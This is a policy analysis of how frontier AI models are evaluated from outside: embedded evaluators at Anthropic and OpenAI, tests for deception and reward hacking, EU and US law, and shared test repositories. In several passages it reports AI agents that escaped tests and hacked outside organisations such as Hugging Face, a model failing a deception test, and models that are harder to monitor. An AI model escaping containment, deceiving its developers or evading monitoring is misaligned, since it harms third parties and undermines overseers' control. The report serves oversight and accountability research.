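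METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, which can include cheating. METR can question copies of the model saved at different points in the run, read records of its attempts and choose what to investigate, but OpenAI chose the run. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring of its models.

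Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). Tests of this kind stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is useful to know what they miss. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December and covers a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. Transluce may read the models' full reasoning, selected tests, and many transcripts from earlier training and testing.

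Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, and publish some of what they learn. This may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire's role is closer to that of a supplier than an inspector. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked very much like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

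The four assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and disclosure periods. In September, the company had already listed seven principles for outside assessors, including that it should have time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense when a finding would show criminals how to get past a safeguard, but it is harder to justify for a finding about the company's conduct, because nobody can exploit that.

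None of the four has published results from these pilots yet. Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027, and Apollo's four months into March.

### Limits on what OpenAI's assessors can publish

Transluce may study models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released ones. Apollo argued for embedding because some of the worst risks arise in internal use, so this condition withholds from the public the results about the models for which embedded access is most valuable. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, so it could act on a bad result, but people outside OpenAI won't know whether it did.

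Apollo has a different restriction. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo can report the gap if the logs show it. If no log exists, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation. Should OpenAI decline, Apollo can say only that it declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that only employees can provide.

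OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. This protection is important and more precise than anything in the Paris Call.

Many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but concluded that the pilots did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI can still meet the pledge, and Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, though the details are not final.

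### The two schemes side by side

| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Nearly that of the company's own risk team | Selected models, records and staff |
| Scope | Broad, including the company's risk reports and research | A separate topic for each assessor |
| Payment | None, but free tokens | None for Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | Any non-public information, in the November assessment | Confidential information |
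| Disclosing redactions | METR may say that they affected its findings | Apollo and Transluce may say the same |
| Delay | METR published a week after its stay ended | OpenAI may request one |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |

Anthropic's scheme is more open on access than OpenAI's, and its broad remit lets evaluators follow up unexpected findings. If METR's staff notice something odd in a training record at Anthropic, they can probably look into it right away. An assessor at OpenAI might first have to ask for more access, which the company could refuse.

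The two companies differ less in what they let evaluators publish. OpenAI barred Transluce from reporting on internal models, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's assessment. In both cases, the public gets conclusions without much of the evidence behind them.

The rules on termination are the least clear. Transluce's published terms allow appeals about access and redactions, first to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but they do not say whether OpenAI may end the pilot early. A fixed term offers some protection, because a company that stops a six-week project in its third week will have to explain why. But the company can decline to renew a finished project without attracting much attention.

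### How independent the evaluators are

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors come from a public authority and the bank cannot remove them.

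METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. That standard would be hard to meet in a small field, where many of the people who can test a frontier model trained, worked or socialised with those who build them. An evaluator could still keep its most closely connected staff off a particular assessment.

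Funding is less of a threat to METR's independence than to most auditors'. METR is funded by donations, refuses any that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct, and has never accepted funding from the companies themselves. The free tokens it gets from developers do leave it vulnerable, because it also uses them for its general research and engineering. A developer that stopped supplying them over an assessment it disliked would harm that work too.

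Governments can have a similar influence. AISI is one of METR's donors, and after AISI's agents attacked real people in July, AISI planned an independent review by METR. METR may do that review well, but an evaluator should prominently disclose that it is examining one of its funders, whether the funder is a government or a company.

Accenture may have a larger conflict of interest. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture makes its money by helping businesses and governments use AI. If many of those clients use Claude, a damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic admits that independent evaluation does not yet have a settled funding system.

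The companies also influence who does the work. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee in the pilot, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, because an evaluator with deep access is an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public models in March, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. But a developer could also use security as a pretext for rejecting a persistent critic, and an evaluator that expects this may send someone more agreeable.

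The evaluators answer that they can describe the limits on their work. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and regards it as an essential part of its agreement. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. METR used the same right in November. Without its disclosure, outsiders would not know how much Anthropic removed, and Byrne could not have asked about it.

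This safeguard makes quiet censorship difficult, but it works by embarrassing the company, so it depends on somebody caring enough to object. Anthropic's redactions led to critical articles and a letter from a parliamentary committee, but the evidence stayed secret.

Gyges wrote in September, before METR had published anything from the embedded assessment. The November review weakens the claim that METR is too close to Anthropic to disagree with it in public. The point about authority still stands, because METR can say that a threshold may have been crossed but cannot make Anthropic act. METR also found the overall risk to be low, which Anthropic could easily accept. The arrangement has not yet been tested in a harder case, in which an evaluator concludes that a model is too dangerous to use and the company stands to lose billions if it agrees.

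### Standards for outside evaluators

Anthropic noted in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. General standards for outside evaluation exist, but only in draft or voluntary form. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators, has published one, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI.

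A standard like AEF-1 helps most if several evaluators use it. Readers could then compare Transluce's conditions at OpenAI with METR's at Anthropic without reading two sets of negotiated terms. It would also help evaluators negotiate, because a small non-profit seeking the right to disclose redactions could point to a common rule instead of asking for a favour. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and a company can choose an evaluator that does not insist on it.

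AVERI, an institute founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants something closer to financial auditing. In January 2026 it proposed four "AI assurance levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They range from a time-limited check of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. OpenAI's pilots presumably belong near the lower end, because they are short and the company decides on access. METR's position at Anthropic might rank higher, though METR still relies on systems and records that Anthropic controls.

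The levels would be a useful addition to the Paris Call's vague phrase "credible, competent and independent". A government could require a higher level for a model that might escape correction than for one that makes video avatars. So far, AVERI's scale is a proposal that no Paris signatory has to follow, and the most detailed rules in use are those the developers negotiated for themselves.

### Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere

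The other large developers that signed have no part in these agreements. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. Three of the five did not sign the Paris Call, and Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere are not on METR's list. Microsoft does have an existing arrangement with a government evaluator, its May 2026 partnership with AISI. The duty to act consistently with existing arrangements probably adds very little for Mistral and Cohere.

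They are also smaller than OpenAI and Anthropic, and their models are less capable. A company could reasonably argue that its risks are too small to justify six resident evaluators, though it would be judging those risks itself.

Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, and Cohere publishes those of some, mostly for non-commercial research. An evaluator who downloads a model's weights doesn't need to work in the developer's office and can publish the results without showing them to the developer first. The developer has no contract that lets it redact the results, and it cannot end the evaluator's access.

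Other people can also repeat the tests on exactly the same model. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's work inside Anthropic is hard to repeat, because Anthropic would also have to let in any second evaluator who doubted METR's estimate.

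But this freedom begins only when the developer releases the weights, which it cannot take back. If a test then shows that the model can help someone make a weapon, people who have already downloaded it keep their copies. A company that offers a closed model can withdraw it or add a filter the same day. Access before release is therefore more important for open-weight models than for closed ones, even though evaluators have less need to ask for access afterwards.

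An evaluator who wants to test an open-weight model before release still needs the developer's permission. The developers who signed the Paris Call did not promise to have anyone measure how easily the safeguards can be removed. Mistral or Cohere could easily allow such a test by giving an evaluator the weights a few weeks early and promising to wait for the results before releasing the model.

Publishing a model's weights does not give outsiders access to the company's training records. To find out whether a model misbehaved in training, an evaluator would have to work inside Mistral, as METR did at Anthropic.

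### An industry body, or testing by rivals

In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN story cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

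FINRA is a private organisation funded by the American brokerage firms it oversees. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine them or expel them from the business. A similar body for AI could fund testers without letting each developer choose its own, and it would also cover Google, which the Paris Call does not bind.

FINRA has this power because American law requires most brokers to join and a federal agency supervises it. Without such a law, an AI body could be only as strict as its members allowed, since a developer that failed a test could leave. The three companies would also write rules for their competitors, and might choose tests that only large developers can easily afford. The talks are most promising as preparation for a law. OpenAI already supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require embedded evaluators.

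In the same month, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, proposed that developers test each other's models before release. He named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". Rivals have no reason to be lenient, and they have the skills and computing power that most independent evaluators lack.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried this on a small scale in 2025, when Anthropic put OpenAI's models through long simulated situations with high stakes. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned in these tests than one of Anthropic's own Claude models. Anthropic thought such exchanges were useful because no single team can explore all the ways to design a test scenario.

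The exercise is encouraging, but it involved two companies that had chosen to cooperate. Under Musk's plan, a company could delay a competitor's product by exaggerating a fault, or two companies could test each other leniently. Each would also learn about the other's unreleased models, and neither would be likely to give a rival the access that METR has at Anthropic. Chinese participation would be even harder because the US government has restricted which companies may use an American model. Testing by rivals would work better for narrow questions, such as whether a filter blocks requests about pathogens, than for judging how a company trains and supervises its models.

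Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance laboratory at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without measurement standards, a way to tell the right people about a failed check, a clear division of responsibilities, and a requirement that the company fix what they find. Evaluators can write the standards, and AEF-1 is a start. Only someone with power over the company can require it to fix faults, and neither METR nor a rival developer has that power.

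## Evaluation required by law in the European Union and the United States

METR and the assessors at OpenAI see what developers agree to show them, but legislators have begun to require outside scrutiny. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand access to general-purpose AI models, test them, restrict their sale and fine their developers. American states rely more on publication and incident reports, although Illinois will also require audits from 2028. These laws apply to companies because of where they do business, so they can also bind Google and Meta, which did not sign the Paris Call.

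### How the Commission gets access to a model

The EU's AI Act sets rules for anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The rules are strictest for models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission's AI Office could enforce them.

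The AI Office usually starts by asking for documents. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the Commission to explain why it wants the information and to set a deadline. The Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and the company remains responsible even if its lawyers wrote them.

As a next step, the AI Office may test the model under the European Commission's *Article 92* if the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. One likely trigger is an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 outside experts. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

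This power allows the Commission to investigate models but does not create a licensing system. A developer does not have to wait for the Commission to test a model before releasing it, and the Commission may never test it.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires access to suit the purpose of the test. The European Commission can ask for access to an ordinary programming interface, the weights, the source code or the computers that run the model, and for every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can therefore demand by law much of the access to the model that METR gets at Anthropic by agreement, but it would have to request internal records separately.

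The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the test, such as a connection too slow for thousands of runs. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise the developer could read their prompts and prepare a defence before they finish.

### Who may test for the Commission

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. To judge their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider their contracts over at least the previous twelve months with any developer, not only the one whose model is being tested. The Paris signatories did not define their phrase "credible, competent and independent", and they could use these criteria to judge independence.

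The test may be awkward to apply, because many of the people who know how to evaluate frontier models already work with the developers. The Commission can directly appoint members of its scientific panel, which lists Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk of METR as members. Both organisations have agreements with developers. The Commission only has to take such ties into account, so it could still appoint either man, but the developer would have obvious grounds to object.

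A developer may send the Commission its objections to an expert, but the Commission can end the appointment on that basis only if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. Developers therefore have much less influence than OpenAI has over Transluce's pilot, in which OpenAI must approve each employee.

The Commission may lack staff more than legal powers. The Next Web reported that the unit enforcing these rules had 36 people when the powers took effect, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Britain's AISI, which cannot compel anyone, has more than 100 technical staff.

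In November, CeSIA and two other organisations urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including their evaluation results. They argued that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires developers to test their models but does not by itself require them to use outside evaluators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, goes further. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

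In the Code's chapter on safety and security, developers agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators should get enough time, computing power and information, and, where appropriate, access to the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and a version with few safeguards.

A developer can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through a full assessment. The second is when the developer looked for a qualified evaluator early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

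The exception for similar models makes sense for small updates, but the developer makes the comparison. A developer could use its own figures, like those Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1, to argue that its new model is safer, and so avoid the outside test that would have checked those figures. The exception for failed searches should be harder to use. METR, Apollo and SecureBio are well known, so a large developer could hardly claim that it didn't know of a qualified evaluator, though it might find none of them available.

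Six of the ten companies on the first Paris list were among the Code's early signatories in August 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Domyn. The other four (Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Sakana AI) were not. Google and Meta are not on the list; Google signed the Code, but Meta refused.

For those six companies, the Code makes the Paris Call somewhat stronger. They promised in Paris to support outside evaluation in keeping with "existing practices and arrangements", and the Code is arguably one of those arrangements. If Mistral released a model with systemic risk, it would struggle to cite existing practice as a reason to refuse outside evaluation. The Code also has some legal effect, because *Article 101* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to consider a company's commitments in such codes when it sets a fine.

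Under the Code, developers send the AI Office a full report on each model, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave sensitive commercial information out of the summary.

### ENISA and the American models

In September 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to two of the most capable American models. According to Arise TV, a Commission spokesperson told reporters on 10 September that ENISA was evaluating Anthropic's Mythos 5 and had received access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's headline, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, went slightly further, since the spokesperson had confirmed only access to Astra, not testing.

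It is also unclear whether these were tests under the AI Act. The Act gives the Commission, not ENISA, the power to demand access to a model. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, reports that Anthropic granted access after discussions with the Commission, which sounds more like a negotiation than a formal demand.

The prospect of a formal demand may still have helped. In May, IAPP quoted a Commission spokesperson saying the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos, "if needed", once its powers began in August. Anthropic agreed in principle in June, but ENISA did not get a model until September, about five weeks after the powers took effect and five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos. OpenAI was faster, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, but this was still too late to influence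 the release.

Techzine reported that ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and that after 30 June Mythos 5 had remained available only to approved American organisations. Under the Act, the Commission may have no right to demand a model that its developer doesn't offer in the EU, even though someone elsewhere could use it to attack European hospitals or banks.

The Commission and ENISA are also working with the EU's Joint Research Centre on a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. They will need a secure platform because OpenAI and AISI both failed to contain agents in their own tests.

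### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first big case concerns the agents that escaped from tests in the summer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests sent under the new powers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

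Uuk reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

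The companies may have a good defence. Article 2(8) of the Act, quoted in an analysis by Apollo Research, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts testing outside the Commission's authority, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether that authority covers models that escape a test.

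The exemption has a sensible purpose, since a university should be able to experiment without complying with rules written for products. It also fits part of the OpenAI case well, because one of the two escaped models was only for internal research.

The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public. If OpenAI was already selling it in the EU at the time of the test, an exemption for work done before release might not apply. Bloomberg's sources also said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, a developer's duty to control the risks of its products extends to how it tests them.

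Some lawyers would extend the Act further. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company never releases may still fall under it. Apollo thinks there is a case for applying the Act once a company starts using an AI system internally. This would help more with an agent that writes a developer's software every day than with one that escaped from a test.

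The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Legislators were thinking of planned trials outside the laboratory, so the wording fits an accidental escape badly. Still, it would be strange for a developer to lose the exemption by running a careful field trial but keep it after its agents accidentally hacked a real company.

OpenAI could also object to the timing, because it disclosed the break-in in July, before the Commission could fine anyone. The implementing regulation allows fines for up to five years after the conduct, but the company could argue that this does not cover conduct from before the Commission had the power to impose them.

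The Commission's argument therefore seems much stronger for a model already on sale than for an unreleased one. If the exemption covers unreleased models, European law would be weakest during internal research, where Apollo expects some of the worst loss-of-control risks to arise.

### Publication and incident reports in California and New York

No U.S. federal law requires outside testing of frontier models, so states have written their own rules. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both place their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

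In California, these companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The summary must include the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though a company that used none can comply by saying so.

California's rule on redactions is more useful than the Paris promise to publish "non-sensitive" findings, because readers at least learn when something has been removed. A developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

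| | EU: AI Act and Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | The Code requires it, with exceptions; the Commission can order its own | Developers disclose how far they used it | No annual independent audit |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

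New York's short deadline is the most striking difference between the two states, but it matters only for events that the law counts as incidents. California counts loss of control of a model as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

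Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so California would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this revealed a greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have disputed both points. The European Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not anyone is injured, and Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act.

Incident reports in California go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which does not publish them individually. From 2027 the office is to publish an anonymized yearly summary, which may show how many serious incidents occurred but not which companies had them.

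### Audits in Illinois and evaluators required by Congress

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

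An auditor, unlike an evaluator, compares a company's conduct with a standard and might confirm only that someone ran the tests. If the standard is the company's own safety framework, a clean audit would show that the company followed the framework, but not that the framework was adequate.

Annual audits are also slow for this industry, since a report on the past twelve months would partly cover models that customers had already replaced. Auditors could do more good by checking things that change slowly, such as whether the incident log is complete and who in the company can stop a release. Auditors will need rules on conflicts of interest as specific as the Commission's, particularly if developers choose and pay them.

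The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would instead require developers to have embedded evaluators. Developers could then no longer end such a scheme or let it expire, and those that admit evaluators would not have to compete with rivals that keep them out.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, and its supporters would then have to introduce it again. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

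The bill's chances have probably improved, but President Trump could still veto it. Rubio-Licht notes that the Trump administration does not accept that AI poses the risks the industry warns about.

### What must follow a failed test

Outside testing can become what Miranda Bogen calls a "checkbox exercise" if developers have no duty to fix what evaluators find. She points to similar disappointments in finance and aviation. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, failed a test for deception, and a developer might want to release such a model anyway.

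Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask a developer to add safeguards if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses could be fined up to €600 million if its worldwide turnover is €20 billion. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is preliminary evidence of a breach.

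But the Commission does not have to do any of this. No test result automatically triggers a restriction, and the Act sets no limit on how often a model may deceive people. Officials would have to decide that the result was serious enough to act on and defend that decision, if necessary before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel a fine or increase it. They might hesitate if the model was popular or its developer European.

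In California, whether a developer can legally release a model that fails the test depends largely on its own safety framework. A release would break the law if the framework rules it out, but a developer that has committed only to "consider" the result can release the model after doing so. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small compared with what Anthropic expects to invest in independent evaluation.

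The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was stricter. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state later replaced it with requirements closer to California's.

Bogen's criticism therefore applies well to the American state laws. It applies less to the EU, which can require a developer to fix a fault. The Commission has yet to show that it will use this power, and its handling of OpenAI and Anthropic will be the first real evidence.

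A power to order repairs is also of little use if the authority doesn't know about the fault. American regulators could ground any aircraft, but they had delegated much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes killed 346 people before the regulators grounded the plane. An AI authority that relied on developers' own tests could miss faults in the same way.

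Tests of propensity are still unreliable, and a ban on releasing any model that fails a test, though perhaps the simplest rule, would give developers a reason to choose easy tests. A more modest rule would require a developer to report a failed test to the authority and hold back the release until the authority responded. The authority would then have to make a decision.

Even then, the public might not learn the results. Experts who test a model for the Commission must keep sensitive information confidential, and the rules on these evaluations do not require the Commission to publish the findings.

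The implementing regulation does let the Commission challenge excessive secrecy once it has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine. It can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a redacted copy and describe what it removed. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine business secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, but it must first give the company at least a week to object. Anthropic faced no such procedure when it refused to show a British parliamentary committee the evidence behind METR's assessment.

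## What a shared public repository could contain

No signatory appears to have announced a host, a format or an opening date for the shared repository in the weeks since the signing. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands gives only four examples of what it could contain: red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. Public collections of several of these already exist, and their maintainers have run into problems the signatories would face too.

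A red-teaming protocol is a written plan for attacking a model's safeguards. It specifies which harmful requests to try, how long testers may persist and what counts as a successful attack. AISI, the developers and the security firms they hire could supply protocols, and a small institute that has never attacked a model could follow one. A criminal could also follow a protocol if it is detailed enough.

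Benchmarking tools are sets of tasks and the software that runs and scores them. Universities, companies and institutes write these tools, and anyone with access to a model can use them.

A risk assessment is an argument, usually by the developer, about whether the danger that remains after testing and safeguards is acceptable. Governments would read it, and a hospital choosing between models might too. An outside review, such as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, would belong next to it in the repository.

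The signatories did not define "stress test". Bank supervisors use the term for checking whether a bank would survive a severe recession. The natural equivalent for a model is a test under harsh conditions, with its safeguards off or against persistent attackers. Developers and government institutes hold most of the results of such tests, and a minister would need these results most to find out which model is more dangerous.

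### Company reports at the OECD

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is the nearest thing to a public collection of risk assessments. It grew out of a G7 process that Japan began in 2023, and companies have used it since February 2025 to report how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. They answer a questionnaire on subjects including risk identification, information security, governance and safety research, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

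By the end of November 2026, the OECD listed 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI had each submitted one in 2026. The list also included the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. In May, the OECD (2026) had named Mistral AI among more than 50 organisations that pledged to report, but Mistral was not yet on the list. Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face and Synthesia, which also signed the Paris Call, were not on it either.

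The OECD publishes companies' reports in full without reviewing, verifying or redacting them, and tells companies to leave out anything confidential or otherwise sensitive. This makes the host's job easier because it never has to argue with a company about a redaction, but it also means that each company alone decides what to make public.

The reports describe practices more than results. A company can explain how it tests for biological risks without reporting how its latest model performed. Brookings, an American think tank, found that the format made submissions hard to compare and recommended stronger verification. The OECD has since introduced a second version, with separate questions for companies that build models and companies that only use them. This change should make developers' reports easier to compare with one another, but harder to compare with their own reports from 2025.

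The Paris signatories could link to these reports instead of asking companies to write the same thing twice, but they would still need a place for test results.

### Inspect and its collection of tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released its testing software, *Inspect*, in May 2024 for anyone to use. An evaluation in *Inspect* has three parts. A dataset holds the questions and the correct answers. A solver puts each question to the model and may add steps, such as telling the model to criticise its first answer. A scorer marks the final answer, either by comparing text or by having another model grade it. In one example, Chloe moves a pair of boots from a bathtub to a pantry, and the model has to say where they were at the beginning. Removing the self-criticism step might change the score even if the questions stayed the same.

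Inspect writes a log of every run, which would be a good starting point for a repository record. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, the log includes the model, the task, the settings, the number of tokens used, and each question with the model's answer and score. Inspect can also flag refusals, which helps readers distinguish them from failed attempts. If an evaluator corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old score and can record who changed it and why. Someone could still alter the file in other ways, so the log is a good audit trail only if the evaluator is honest.

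Individual answers matter because a total score can hide why a model failed. In one example from the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Viewer*, a model got a question wrong on one of four attempts because it had trouble forming a correct tool call. A reader who saw only the total might conclude that the model could not do the task.

The full log of a test on pathogens would contain the model's answers about pathogens, which may be unsafe to publish. Inspect's software partly solves this problem because it can read a log's header separately. The header contains the settings and overall scores, but not the questions and answers. For dangerous subjects, the repository could publish the headers and keep the full logs for authorised readers, if someone first checked the headers for sensitive details.

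The UK AI Security Institute and two partners founded *Inspect Evals*, a collection of ready-made tests, in 2024. It includes 3,668 multiple-choice questions that roughly measure hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and 40 professional-level hacking challenges. For loss of control, it has ten tasks from Google DeepMind that test abilities a model would need to spread by itself, such as setting up an email account or installing a copy of a model. Google did not sign the Paris Call, but signatories can still use its tests.

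The collection has had to limit who may add to it. According to the package page for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains it and accepts code only from contributors it has already approved. Others can list tests in a register that links to a fixed version of each test in its author's own files. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes the quality checks on these outside tests as "fairly minimal". Money has also been a concern, and the collection's earlier managers sought funding on Manifund, a website where donors support projects. A Paris repository with no budget would probably have to choose between admitting poor entries and admitting very few.

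### How one model can have four different scores

A repository of results needs a standard format because honest evaluators can report very different numbers for the same model. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the developer's safeguards block nine attempts in ten at random, the chance of success falls to 2% for a single attempt and about 18% for ten.

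| | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | 20% | 89% |
| Safeguards on | 2% | 18% |

All four figures are correct, so a developer could put 2% in a press release while a critic quoted 89%. The safeguards also help less against a patient attacker, who would still have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Cost therefore matters too. At $50 per attempt, a first success would cost an attacker an average of $250 without safeguards and $2,500 with them.

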